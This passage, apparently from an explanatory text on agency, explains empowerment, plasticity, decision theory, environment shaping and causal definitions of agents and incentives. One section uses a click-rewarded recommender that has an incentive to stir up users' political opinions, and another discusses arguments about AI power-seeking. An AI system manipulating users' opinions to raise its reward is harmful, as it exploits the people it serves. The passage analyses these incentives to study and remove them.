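Massey and a co-author proved this conservation law in 2005 for whole sequences. Abel and colleagues prove it for any two stretches of time, provided everything is conditional on what came before them.

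The conflict theorem follows because the shared information cannot exceed what the signals are able to carry. Take a stretch with k actions, each chosen from |A| possibilities, and l observations, each with |O| possibilities. Then, for one agent and one environment,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(k log₂ |A|, l log₂ |O|).

The paper's printed formula counts each stretch as one step shorter than it is, which would make the limit zero for a single action and a single observation. Abel and colleagues also show that the limit is tight. Under mild conditions, plasticity reaches the limit for some agents and environments, which forces empowerment to zero, and the reverse holds for others.

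Consider an agent that presses one of two buttons at random, sees a light that is either red or green, and then presses the button that matches the light. There are two actions but only one observation, which can carry at most 1 bit. How that bit divides depends on how well the first press controls the light:

| How often the light disobeys the first press | Empowerment | Plasticity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
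| Never | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Half of the time | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the agent determines the light completely, so it learns nothing new from seeing it. In the last row, the first press has no effect, so the light is entirely new information to the agent and determines the second press. The middle row is the faulty switch from earlier. The agent has 0.19 bits of control over the light, and the other 0.81 bits can influence what it does next.

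Under the theorem, an agent can sometimes gain one capacity without losing any of the other. For example, it could fully control the original light with its first press and use its second press to copy a second light that comes on at random. It would then have 1 bit of plasticity and 1 bit of empowerment. The two capacities conflict only when the signals can carry no more information, and only within the same stretch of time. Abel and colleagues note that an agent could alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment.

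### Is anything with both capacities an agent?

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This gives sensible answers in some cases. It excludes the heater on a timer, which responds to nothing, and a weather station that only records, since its records don't affect its later measurements.

The thermostat is harder to classify. Its readings fully determine whether it heats, so anyone who has the readings learns nothing more from its actions. The directed information from its actions to its later readings is therefore zero. Measured on its own, the thermostat has no empowerment and is not an agent, although it warms the house. The same is true of any system whose observations fully determine its actions. Similarly, every agent has zero plasticity in a fully deterministic environment, which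 Abel and colleagues admit "may appear puzzling at first". They suggest measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs rather than on its actions, since even a deterministic environment can surprise an agent that forgets.

Taking the maximum over all the controllers that could run the same boiler avoids the problem with the thermostat. This is closer to the original definition of empowerment. In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues stress that it concerns the effect of an action when someone intervenes to set it, regardless of what the agent would have chosen. The maximum is above zero, but it describes the boiler and the house, so it would be the same for any thermostat.

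The proposal also does not distinguish an agent from its environment. In any pair, each side's capacity to influence is the other side's capacity to be influenced. If both capacities are above zero for the heating system, they are also above zero for the house, so the house would count as an agent too. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to be the active source of the interaction to rule this out. Two-way influence may be necessary for agency, but something else has to distinguish the two sides. Abel and colleagues leave a full analysis to later work.

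Researchers have only begun to compute plasticity. In September 2026, Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, published a method for finding policies with high plasticity, based on an equation like the one that gave the best policy for insulating the house. With s and a for the previous state and action, and s′ and a′ for the next ones, it is

V*(s, a) = max over π of E[ log( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γ V*(s′, a′) ].

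E is the average over what may happen next, π is the probability of the next action given the new state, and q is the probability of that action when the new state is unknown. The logarithm is the reward. If two new states are equally likely and the agent always takes one action in the first and a different action in the second, then π is 1 and q is ½, so the agent receives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If only one new state is possible, the reward is zero.

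In a test environment with two states and two actions, the method produced a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The lack of empowerment is expected because Lucas and Precup prove that their method can always choose a deterministic policy, which has no empowerment when measured on its own. Their largest test used a 35-cell grid with two rooms. In one room the agent could move freely, and in the other every action sent it to a random place. The agent headed for the random room. An agent maximizing empowerment would head for the other room, because its actions have no reliable effect in the random one.

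The agent in the random room responds to a great deal but has nothing useful to learn, so high plasticity doesn't mean that an agent adapts well. Lucas and Precup call their work preliminary. Some policies that were equally good according to their equation had different amounts of plasticity under Abel and colleagues' definition, so the equation doesn't capture that definition exactly. Their method also uses a table of every state and action, and they haven't yet developed a version that learns from experience in larger environments.

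### What these measures leave out

Klyubin and colleagues write that empowerment "quantifies what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does." The robot in the corridor has an empowerment of 1.58 bits even if it never moves. A high value does not show that the agent will use its options, that it seeks the effects it could have, or that it would gain anything by producing them. The versions for one agent and one environment depend on behaviour, but they measure how well one set of signals predicts another. That predictability can be zero even when the agent's actions have large effects, as in the thermostat example.

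These quantities also include only changes that reach the agent's own observations. A factory could warm a river by several degrees, but if none of its instruments measure the river or anything the river affects, that ability adds nothing to its empowerment. Someone who wants to know how the factory could affect the fish would have to measure the channel from the factory's actions to the river itself.

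Finally, bits measure how many outcomes an agent can tell apart, not how much those outcomes matter. A reliable switch that changes the colour of a lamp gives an agent 1 bit, and so does a reliable switch that opens a dam.

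## When it pays to change the environment

Whether a switch that opens a dam is worth using depends on what its owner cares about and expects to happen. Decision theory combines the two by scoring an act by its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But the best-known version of the theory starts from an assumption that seems to rule out changing the environment.

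### States that no act can change

The statistician Leonard Savage published that version in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage separates outcomes, which are what the agent cares about, from states of the world, which are features the agent is unsure of and has no control over. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to no rain. If f is the act, f(s) its outcome in state s, and u the utility of an outcome, then

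U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s).

The probability P(s) is the same for every act. This assumption is right for carrying an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. But it excludes any act that makes one state more likely than another, so someone who seeds clouds cannot treat "rain" and "no rain" as the states.

The mistake is easy to make in ordinary cases. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam and values the four possible outcomes like this:

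| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. If "pass" and "fail" are states with fixed probabilities, she should not study, whatever those probabilities are. But she believes she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and only a 20% chance if she doesn't.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, allows for this by using the probability of each state given the act:

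U(a) = Σ u(a, s) × P(s | a).

Studying is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

She could also keep Savage's formula and choose different states. The philosopher David Lewis used "dependency hypotheses", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes as complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The student needs only three: she will pass whatever she does, she will pass only if she studies, or she will fail whatever she does. If studying never causes anyone to fail, the probabilities of the three, given her beliefs, are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Studying doesn't change which one is true, so Savage's formula applies and again gives 0.1 and −0.6.

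Savage's framework can therefore represent influence, provided the states describe what each act would lead to. An agent that lists only "pass" and "fail" as states, or only "cold house" and "warm house", will treat the outcome as fixed even though its acts could change it.

### Which dependencies count as influence?

Jeffrey's P(s | a) measures how strongly an act indicates a state, and an act can indicate a state without affecting it. If the weather is usually mild when a boiler is off, then a boiler that is off is evidence of mild weather to someone who can't see outside. Switching the boiler off still doesn't warm the street. Evidential decision theorists use Jeffrey's formula as it stands, while causal decision theorists count only the differences that the act would make. Kevin Dorst, writing on counterfactuals and decision theory, gives a test from Allan Gibbard and William Harper.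 A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold after the first exactly when it would hold after the second.

The two theories conflict in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains £1,000, and an opaque box contains either £1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Last night a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose you are 95% sure that the prediction is right. On the evidential theory, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = £950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = £51,000. A causal theorist replies that your choice can't change what is already in the box. If the million is there with probability p, taking only the opaque box is worth £1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth £1,000 more, whatever p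 is.

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski says that there are more channels of influence under the evidential theory than under the causal theory. Shaping the environment requires causal influence, and taking one box does not change what either box contains. Both sides can still agree about an earlier choice. Someone who knows that the predictor will study them tomorrow could train themselves today to take one box, which would cause the predictor to put the million in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal theorist can recommend this training and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the choice comes.

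### The value of the next situation

In a Markov decision process, the dependence of states on acts is part of the model. The value of taking action a in state s, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

V(s′) is the best total reward the agent can expect from the next state. In a contextual bandit, the second term is the same for every action, so the best action is the one with the largest immediate reward.

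The role of shaping is clearest in the difference between two actions, a and b:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = R(s, a) − R(s, b) + γ × Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] × V(s′).

The last term is the whole value of influencing the next state. It is zero if both actions lead to each next state with the same probability, or if all the next states are equally good. It is also zero when γ is zero, because the agent then places no value on anything later.

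The earlier calculation for the heated house was in winters. This one is in hours and uses new numbers. The temperature outside stays at 10 degrees, and the owner keeps the house at 20. Without insulation, the house needs 2 units of heat an hour. Insulation halves that, which saves 1 unit in every later hour, but installing it takes 12 units now.

Over n later hours, insulating gains n − 12, so it pays only if the house will be in use for more than 12 later hours. If there is no fixed end but later hours count for less, the savings are worth

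γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ).

This is more than 12 only if γ is greater than 12/13, or about 0.92:

| Discount factor γ | Value of later savings | Gain from insulating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 |
| 12/13 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 87 |

The first row is for a one-step optimiser, which maximises only the present reward, so it never insulates, even if insulation would save 1,000 units in every later hour.

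A short planning horizon can have the same effect. Suppose a model predictive controller can choose to insulate a house but plans only ten hours ahead. Insulating would save 10 over those ten hours and cost 12, so the controller doesn't do it. It replans every hour and gets the same result each time. Each plan is the best one for the hours it covers, but the controller will never insulate the house, however long the house stands.

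The discount factor can also represent the risk that the benefit will end. If there is a 1 in 13 chance each hour that someone will demolish the house, the expected savings are exactly 12, even for an owner who cares about all hours equally. If the insulation needs repairs that cost 0.25 units per hour, it saves only 0.75 units per hour, and the owner needs more than 16 later hours to recover the cost. In colder weather, when it is 0 degrees outside, insulation saves 2 units per hour and pays for itself after 6 hours.

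### Moving first against a rival

An agent's environment often includes other agents who, unlike the weather, react to what it does. Kirsh points out in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* that microeconomists usually assume a single firm cannot alter the market price. That assumption is reasonable for one wheat farm among thousands, but not for one of only two sellers in a market.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, so the first firm earns

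q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

If the two firms choose their outputs at the same time, which economists call Cournot competition, neither can respond to the other's choice. Each treats its rival's output as a state in Savage's sense and picks the best response to it, which for the first firm is q₁ = (12 − q₂) / 2. Both outputs are best responses only when each firm produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

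Now let the first firm choose its output publicly before its rival decides. The rival will respond with (12 − q₁) / 2, and the price will also work out at (12 − q₁) / 2. The first firm therefore earns

q₁ × (12 − q₁) / 2,

which is largest when q₁ is 6. The rival then makes 3 and the price is 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. This is the Stackelberg model.

The extra profit comes from the rival's response. If a firm raises its output from 4 to 5 and its rival stays at 4, the price falls to 3 and the firm earns 15, which is less than before. If the rival sees the increase and cuts back to 3.5, the price is 3.5 and the firm earns 17.5, which is more than before.

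The advantage depends on commitment. Once the rival has settled on 3, the first firm would earn more, 20.25, by cutting its output to 4.5, and a rival who expected that cut would not have settled on 3. The first firm therefore gains by making its output hard to change, for instance by signing delivery contracts. An agent that maximised its empowerment would avoid such contracts because they remove options.

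In the simultaneous game, the two outputs of 4 form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Demski's essay observes that this reasoning accounts for the direct effects of a player's actions but ignores how other players learn its strategy and adjust to it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who will play many rounds can do well by going straight more often than would make sense in a single round, because opponents learn to swerve.

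The evidential theory adds a third possibility when the firms choose at the same time but the first is certain that its rival thinks exactly as it does and will pick the same output, q. On this theory, the first firm should maximise q × (12 − 2q), which means making 3.

| What the first firm assumes about its rival's output | First firm's output | Rival's output | Price | First firm earns | Rival earns |
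|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is fixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| It will adjust to the first firm's output | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| It will match the first firm's output | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

The first firm shapes its environment only in the second row. In the third it gains because the two firms reason alike, and a causal theorist would advise it to make 4.5 when its rival makes 3. The second row also shows that shaping the environment can benefit one agent and harm another. The first firm gains 2 by moving first and its rival loses 7, although customers get more of the product at a lower price.

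### Arranging the world to make later action easier

Researchers who studied how machines learn to plan used to assume that an agent exploits whatever regularities it finds in the world. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, added that an agent that stays in one world for a long time can create and maintain regularities. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already considered how an agent might impose order on its surroundings to learn more effectively, and what trade-offs that would involve. Hammond, Converse and J. W. Grass returned to the subject in *The stabilization of environments* (1995).

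Agre and Horswill give everyday examples of stabilisation. People put tools back where they belong, restock the pantry before it is empty, and leave things by the door as soon as they realise they need to take them to work. These habits reduce the number of different situations a person has to deal with. Someone who always returns the hammer to its hook needs only one way of finding it.

Putting away a hammer has the same structure as the insulation problem, with smaller numbers. Suppose it takes 10 seconds, and leaving the hammer out creates a one in five chance of a two-minute search next time. Putting it away then avoids an average of 24 seconds of searching, more than making up for the 10 seconds by the next use. A one-step optimiser would leave the hammer out because it counts only the immediate 10 seconds.

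Kirsh distinguishes three ways a creature can improve its prospects: adapt to its environment, move to another one, or adapt the environment itself. He represents a task as a graph in which the points are states and the links are actions, with some states counting as success. Redesigning the environment changes this graph. A New Caledonian crow that makes a hooked twig adds links, because it can now reach insects that it couldn't reach before. A squirrel that stores nuts in autumn lowers its chance of ever being in the state where it has to find one under the snow.

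Kirsh explains the squirrel's behaviour as an investment. Nuts are easy to gather in autumn and hard to find in winter, so gathering them early is worthwhile if it saves more effort later than it takes now, with some allowance for risk. He adds that a creature has more time to spare at some points than at others, and can't be sure it will be free to do a job at the last minute. It should therefore do more maintenance when it has time, and more still if it doesn't know when it will next have the chance.

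Kirsh also counts it as redesign when a creature avoids hard cases, as when a beaver rejects a stream that would be difficult to dam and looks for an easier one. He grants that this changes nothing physically, so the beaver's choice is closer to moving to a new environment than to altering its current one.

Some changes to the environment make the possible moves easier to think about without changing what they are. Kirsh reports that people counting 30 coins got the answer wrong more than half the time when they could not touch or point at the coins, about 35% of the time when they could point, and about 20% of the time when they could move them. In a pilot study, people looked for the longest of 20 scattered sticks. Those who could not touch, point at or rearrange the sticks took over 55% longer and made more than three times as many errors as those who could handle them freely. Most people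 who could move the sticks sorted them into piles, which meant they did not have to remember which ones they had already checked.

Kirsh saw a clearer example in an 18-month-old girl who had twice solved a wooden puzzle and seemed to remember where each piece went. When he gave it to her upside down, she tried one piece in two wrong places before fitting it. Then she turned the board the right way up and quickly finished the puzzle. Turning the board let her use what she already knew, even though it put no pieces in place.

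### Actions that also buy information

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied how to control a system whose workings are not fully known. In papers from 1960 and 1961 he called this problem dual control, because each action both steers the system and reveals more about how it works. The action that steers best now may reveal little, so a good controller sometimes takes one that steers less well but reveals more.

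Suppose the insulating system assigns a 50% probability to the walls already being insulated. It is 20 degrees inside and outside, but a coming cold spell will keep the outside temperature at 10 degrees for 20 hours. Adding insulation takes 12 units. If the walls are bare, it will save 20 units, for a net gain of 8. If they are already insulated, another layer will save nothing and the 12 units will be wasted.

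- Insulate without checking: 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 12 = −2.
- Do nothing: 0.
- Test the walls first: the system uses 2 units to heat the room to 22 degrees and waits an hour. The room cools to 21.6 if the walls are bare and to 21.8 if they are insulated. The system then insulates only bare walls, which gives 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2.

The test is the best choice, even though it wastes heat and makes the room too warm in the short term. A controller that held the room at 20 would learn nothing about the walls that day, because no heat passes through them when the indoor and outdoor temperatures match.

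In principle, the controller can use the equation for Q given above if the state includes all its beliefs as well as the condition of the house. V(s′) then includes the value of learning. In practice, there are usually far too many possible beliefs for an exact solution, so engineers use approximations such as adding small test signals to the controls. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has no such limits, but it is impossible to compute. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that it considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses actions for their total expected reward. Since future rewards count, it may explore to find out which environment it faces.

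Information can be worth a loss now even when an agent can't shape its environment. The service that heats one unrelated house after another might try an unusual setting in one of them to learn whether people like it, and so heat the later ones better. An agent that values the future may therefore accept a loss now either to change its surroundings or to learn more about them.

Kirsh counts both changing the environment and scouting it as redesign. In one of his examples, a lion can attack a herd at once, with an expected value of 4.5, or first climb a hill to see where the large and small animals are, which raises the value to 5. The climb is worthwhile if the lion loses less than 0.5 by making it. Kirsh holds that scouting changes the lion's task, because it changes how far the lion can expect to be from a meal. But the climb changes only what the lion knows, so if "environment" means what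 lies outside the agent, the lion has adapted itself rather than changed its environment.

### When it is better to adapt oneself

An agent that passes briefly through many environments does better to adapt itself than to change them. A traveller, for example, can take a warm jumper with her but has to leave insulation behind. Suppose that each costs 12 units and saves 1 unit of heat an hour. If she spends 5 hours in each of ten houses, she would lose 7 units on every house she insulated, or 70 in total. One jumper would save her 50 units and cost 12.

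The comparison reverses if ten people each spend 5 hours in the same house, one after another. Ten jumpers would cost 120 units and save 50, but insulation would cost 12 and save the same 50. Yet none of them would pay for insulation alone, because each would save only 5. They would have to split the cost, at 1.2 units each, or find a landlord who could charge them for the benefit.

Kirsh's main argument for changing the environment is that a body can't be good at everything. An animal built to run fast on flat ground is unlikely to be agile on rocks, so it may do better to make a path through the rocks than to grow different legs. But a change to the environment can also help with one task and hurt another. A chimpanzee that leaves a good nutcracking stone where it will next need one saves itself a search, but predators may learn to wait there. Kirsh therefore counts a change as an improvement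 only if it raises the creature's total success across all its tasks.

The same reasoning limits what anyone can predict from a calculation of gains. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises arguments that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for many goals. He argues that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Similarly, the first row of gains above 12 shows that insulating would save heat, but an owner who loves the look of bare stone walls may leave them alone.

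An uncertain agent usually does better to adapt itself at first. Someone who finds the jumper too warm can take it off, but can't recover the 12 units spent on insulating a house that didn't need it. Waiting makes more sense if the agent will soon learn more, and less if the chance to make the change will pass.

Avoiding difficulty can also prevent learning. A young beaver that had dammed only easy streams would have trouble if a drought left it with only hard ones. Kirsh assumes that the creatures that avoid hard cases have already finished learning.

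Beliefs are meant to match the environment, so an agent should correct a mistaken belief by changing the belief. If a thermometer reads 18 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, its owner wants the reading to change. Cooling the room to 18 degrees would also remove the error, but the thermometer would be no better at measuring the next room.

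## Influence that is aimed at and influence that is a side effect

A rock that rolls into a pipe and happens to fit will stop the water as well as a plug would, but the rock isn't trying to do anything. A plumber who fits a plug stops the water on purpose. Empowerment cannot capture this difference, because it concerns what a system's actions could change, not why the system takes them.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a plumber blocking a pipe would choose a bigger plug if he knew the pipe was wider, while a rock blocking the pipe would be the same size regardless.

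The same idea applies to one variable at a time. A system's influence on a variable is goal-directed if the system would act differently were its actions to affect that variable differently. It is a side effect if the variable plays no part in why the system acts as it does. For example, the plumber's plug may also silence a gurgle that annoyed the neighbours. The silence is a side effect if the plumber would have fitted the same plug in a pipe that didn't gurgle.

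### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse slips with probability 0.25 and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

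The mouse can reach the cheese by choosing the correct side and not slipping, or by choosing the wrong side and slipping:

- Choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Choose left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The best choice is therefore right. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two values swap and the best choice is left. In general, if the mouse goes where it chose with probability p and the cheese is on the right with probability q, the advantage of choosing right is

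(2p − 1) × (2q − 1).

This is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 before the move and −0.4 after it. If the experimenters instead make the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, the best choice also changes to left. If they make both changes, the best choice is to go right again.

Whether the mouse adapts depends on when the change comes. Suppose it learns over many rounds. If the experimenters move the cheese permanently, the mouse can discover this, switch to the left and get the cheese 70% of the time. This is a pre-policy intervention, which takes effect before the mouse settles on its policy. If they move the cheese for a single round after the mouse has finished learning, it goes right as usual and has a 30% chance of getting the cheese. This is a post-policy intervention, and it cannot show whether the mouse is aiming for the cheese, because the mouse can't adapt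 to a change it doesn't know about.

To represent both kinds of intervention, Kenton and colleagues use a causal model with two layers. Object-level variables describe what happens in one round: the mouse's choice D, its position X and its reward U. Each of these has a mechanism variable, which describes how the object-level variable gets its value. The mechanism for X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for U is where the cheese usually lies, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule. The result is a mechanised causal graph:

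- Object level: choice → position → reward
- Mechanisms: slipperiness of the ice → decision rule ← usual place of the cheese

Each mechanism also has an arrow to its own object-level variable. The arrows into the decision rule run against the order of events in a round. The mouse chooses before it reaches any cheese, but how it chooses depends on where the cheese usually is. Most physical processes have no arrows of this kind. Altitude affects air temperature, for example, but the law connecting them does not depend on what the temperature later affects.

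### From experiments to goals

An experimenter who doesn't know which variables are decisions or goals can find out in three steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
2. Test each arrow between mechanisms to see whether it is "terminal", meaning that it leads from something the system values for its own sake to a decision.
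3. Label the variable at the start of each terminal arrow as a goal, and the one at the end as a decision.

The second step involves two checks. The first is to cut a variable off from everything it affects and see whether the decision rule still responds to that variable's mechanism. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its decision rule stops responding to the slipperiness. This shows that the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The reward affects nothing else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the arrow from its mechanism passes this check.

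The other check is to cut the decision off from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer influences where it goes, its rule should stop responding to where the cheese is. If it still responded, the response would have some other cause. The arrow from the cheese's usual place passes both checks, so the choice is a decision and the reward is its goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph, assuming that agents always choose what is best for their goals and never switch between equally good rules without a reason, and that experimenters can alter the mechanisms however they like. Real animals and programs rarely meet these conditions. The proof also excludes separate agents that share a goal. If a person and a robot both want the same thing, the procedure labels them as a single agent.

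A mouse may care about the cheese even if it doesn't change its behavior when the experimenters change its environment. If the chance of slipping rises from 0.25 to 0.4, for example, choosing right gives a 0.58 chance of getting the cheese and choosing left gives 0.42, so even a perfectly rational mouse would still choose right. Experimenters can conclude that the mouse doesn't care about the cheese only if it makes the same choice after a change that alters the best choice.

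### Incentives to influence a variable

Designers often want to know what a system would aim at before they build it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, therefore ask which variables an optimal system would have a reason to influence, given its objective. Let U be the agent's total utility, and let U(X_d) be the utility it would get if the variable X took the value that decision d would have given it, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

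E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take into account what the agent has observed. In other words, imagine that the agent could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects. It has the incentive if that choice would matter to how well it does.

The paper's main example is a service that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm user clicks on 50% of apolitical posts and 40% of political ones, but that political posts stir her up, and she then clicks on 70% of them. The best policy is to show political posts, which get 0.7 clicks on average instead of 0.5. If she saw a political post but had the opinions she would have had after an apolitical one, she would be calm, and the average would fall to 0.4. The service therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

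The graph alone shows where such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that there can be one on X only if arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the utility:

decision → X → utility.

Here the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks. The service can have an incentive to change opinions only if such a path exists, but whether it does have one also depends on the numbers. If stirred-up users clicked exactly as often as calm ones, the service would gain nothing from stirring them up.

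In the graph of the heated house, arrows run from the heating to the indoor temperature and from there to the reward. Another arrow runs from the heating to the snow on the roof, because the heating melts it. If the snow affects nothing else, the heater has no incentive to melt it, even though it does so every winter. But snow also insulates a roof, and once the graph includes an arrow from the snow to the indoor temperature, an incentive to influence the snow is possible. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how well the designer knows what affects what.

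Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to influence opinions by changing its reward. A separate model predicts how often the user would click if she still held her original opinions, and the service is rewarded for those predicted clicks. Posts still change her opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. With the numbers above, the service would now show apolitical posts. But if calm users clicked on 60% of political posts, it would show those and stir people up as a side effect.

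Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this analysis. Engineers usually train a click model on records of past users, whose opinions may have changed in response to the posts they saw. If posts began to affect people differently, the records would change, then the predictions, and then the recommendations. The recommender's policy would adapt to how it influences people, which is the sign of goal-directed influence. Everitt and colleagues had said that the model must predict what users would click given their original opinions, but their graph looks the same whether it does or not. A mechanised graph shows the difference as an extra arrow from the way people's opinions change to the way the system calculates predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the simpler graphs are reliable only if decision rules are the only mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms.

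An incentive does not show what a particular system is doing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relates intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain from control. A recommender that has never learned that stirred-up users click more has an incentive to stir them up but does not intend to.

### Thermostats, trained networks and language models

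Suppose that someone replaces the boiler in the heated house with a cooling unit that removes 2 degrees an hour, and it is 10 degrees outside. The thermostat still turns the unit on whenever the room is below 20. The room gets colder until the heat coming in through the walls balances the cooling:

0.2 × (10 − T) = 2, which gives T = 0.

The thermostat keeps the cooling unit running at freezing point. By Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have the opposite effect. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

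Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Engineers usually freeze the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once training ends, so the network carries on as before even if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it in the changed environment would change its behavior. The training process is therefore part of an agent, but the frozen network on its own generally isn't one. They accept that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

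The forecast heater is harder to classify. It chooses its settings by searching through plans with an equation that models the house. If an engineer changes the equation so that it represents the unit as cooling the house, the search will find different settings. One could describe this as giving the heater new information, to which it adapts, or as rebuilding it. There is no such doubt about the two-row table for insulating a house, because it contains no information about the effects of insulation that anyone could correct.

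A language model can adapt with its weights frozen. For example, a model might control a house's heating by sending "open" or "close" to a valve. If it is told that a plumber has fitted the valve backwards, and it then sends "close" when the house is cold, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton and colleagues' definition to describe what they call functional agency, which comes in degrees. It requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They say that language models adapt to context and that the thermostat does not adapt at all.

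Miehling and colleagues rate language models lower on representing outcomes because they take the models to work from correlations between prompts and responses. If a model reversed its commands after reading a note about a change it had never experienced, that would be some evidence against the rating. As a control, experimenters would need to check whether the model also reversed its commands after reading that someone had fitted the garden tap backwards. If it did, it would be reacting to the word "backwards" and not to what its actions do to the house. The note also couldn't tell the model which command to send, since following an instruction doesn't require any goal for the temperature. Experimenters can also train a new belief into a model's weights instead of stating it in a note.

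One could still deny that the model's policy changed, because its weights define a fixed rule that maps everything it has read to what it writes, and the note is one more thing it has read. To say that the model adapted, we have to treat the note as information about a mechanism and the model's "policy" as how it behaves after reading the note. The same problem applies to the mouse, because one could describe all its learning as a single fixed rule that maps past rounds to the next choice.

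### A beaver's dam

A beaver's dam raises the water level, which keeps the lodge entrance under water and makes it harder for predators to get in. The pond may also attract frogs. If frogs stopped living in ponds, beavers would presumably still build the same dams, so the frogs are a side effect.

The water level is a less obvious case. To test it, we could let a beaver build on ground so porous that no dam holds back any water. A beaver that gave up or moved to better ground would be adapting to what its dams do. One that kept adding branches whenever it heard running water would be more like the thermostat. Captive beavers have heaped material on loudspeakers playing the sound of running water, so they respond at least partly to the sound. This doesn't settle the matter, because an animal trying to stop a leak can also be wrong about where the leak is.

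Natural selection can play the same role as the thermostat's designers. If dams had made beavers easier to catch, beavers that built fewer dams would have left more offspring, and today's beavers might not build at all. Beavers together with their evolutionary history therefore pass the test, even if no individual beaver does. But nobody in that history considered what a dam would do, so passing the test shows only that beavers build dams because of the effects dams have had, not that anyone wanted those effects.

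Biologists use "niche construction" for changes organisms make to their surroundings that alter natural selection on themselves or other species. The term covers both influence that is aimed at and influence that is a side effect. Earthworms change the soil by burrowing and feeding, and later generations live in the changed soil. This counts as niche construction whether or not the worms would burrow differently if burrowing affected the soil differently.

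Selection can also come to favour a behaviour because of its side effects. Suppose that the ponds beavers create happen to help the trees they eat grow. Beavers that build dams will then have more food and may therefore leave more offspring. After enough generations, the species might build as much as it does partly because of the trees, although no beaver has ever connected them with its dam.

### How much depends on the description

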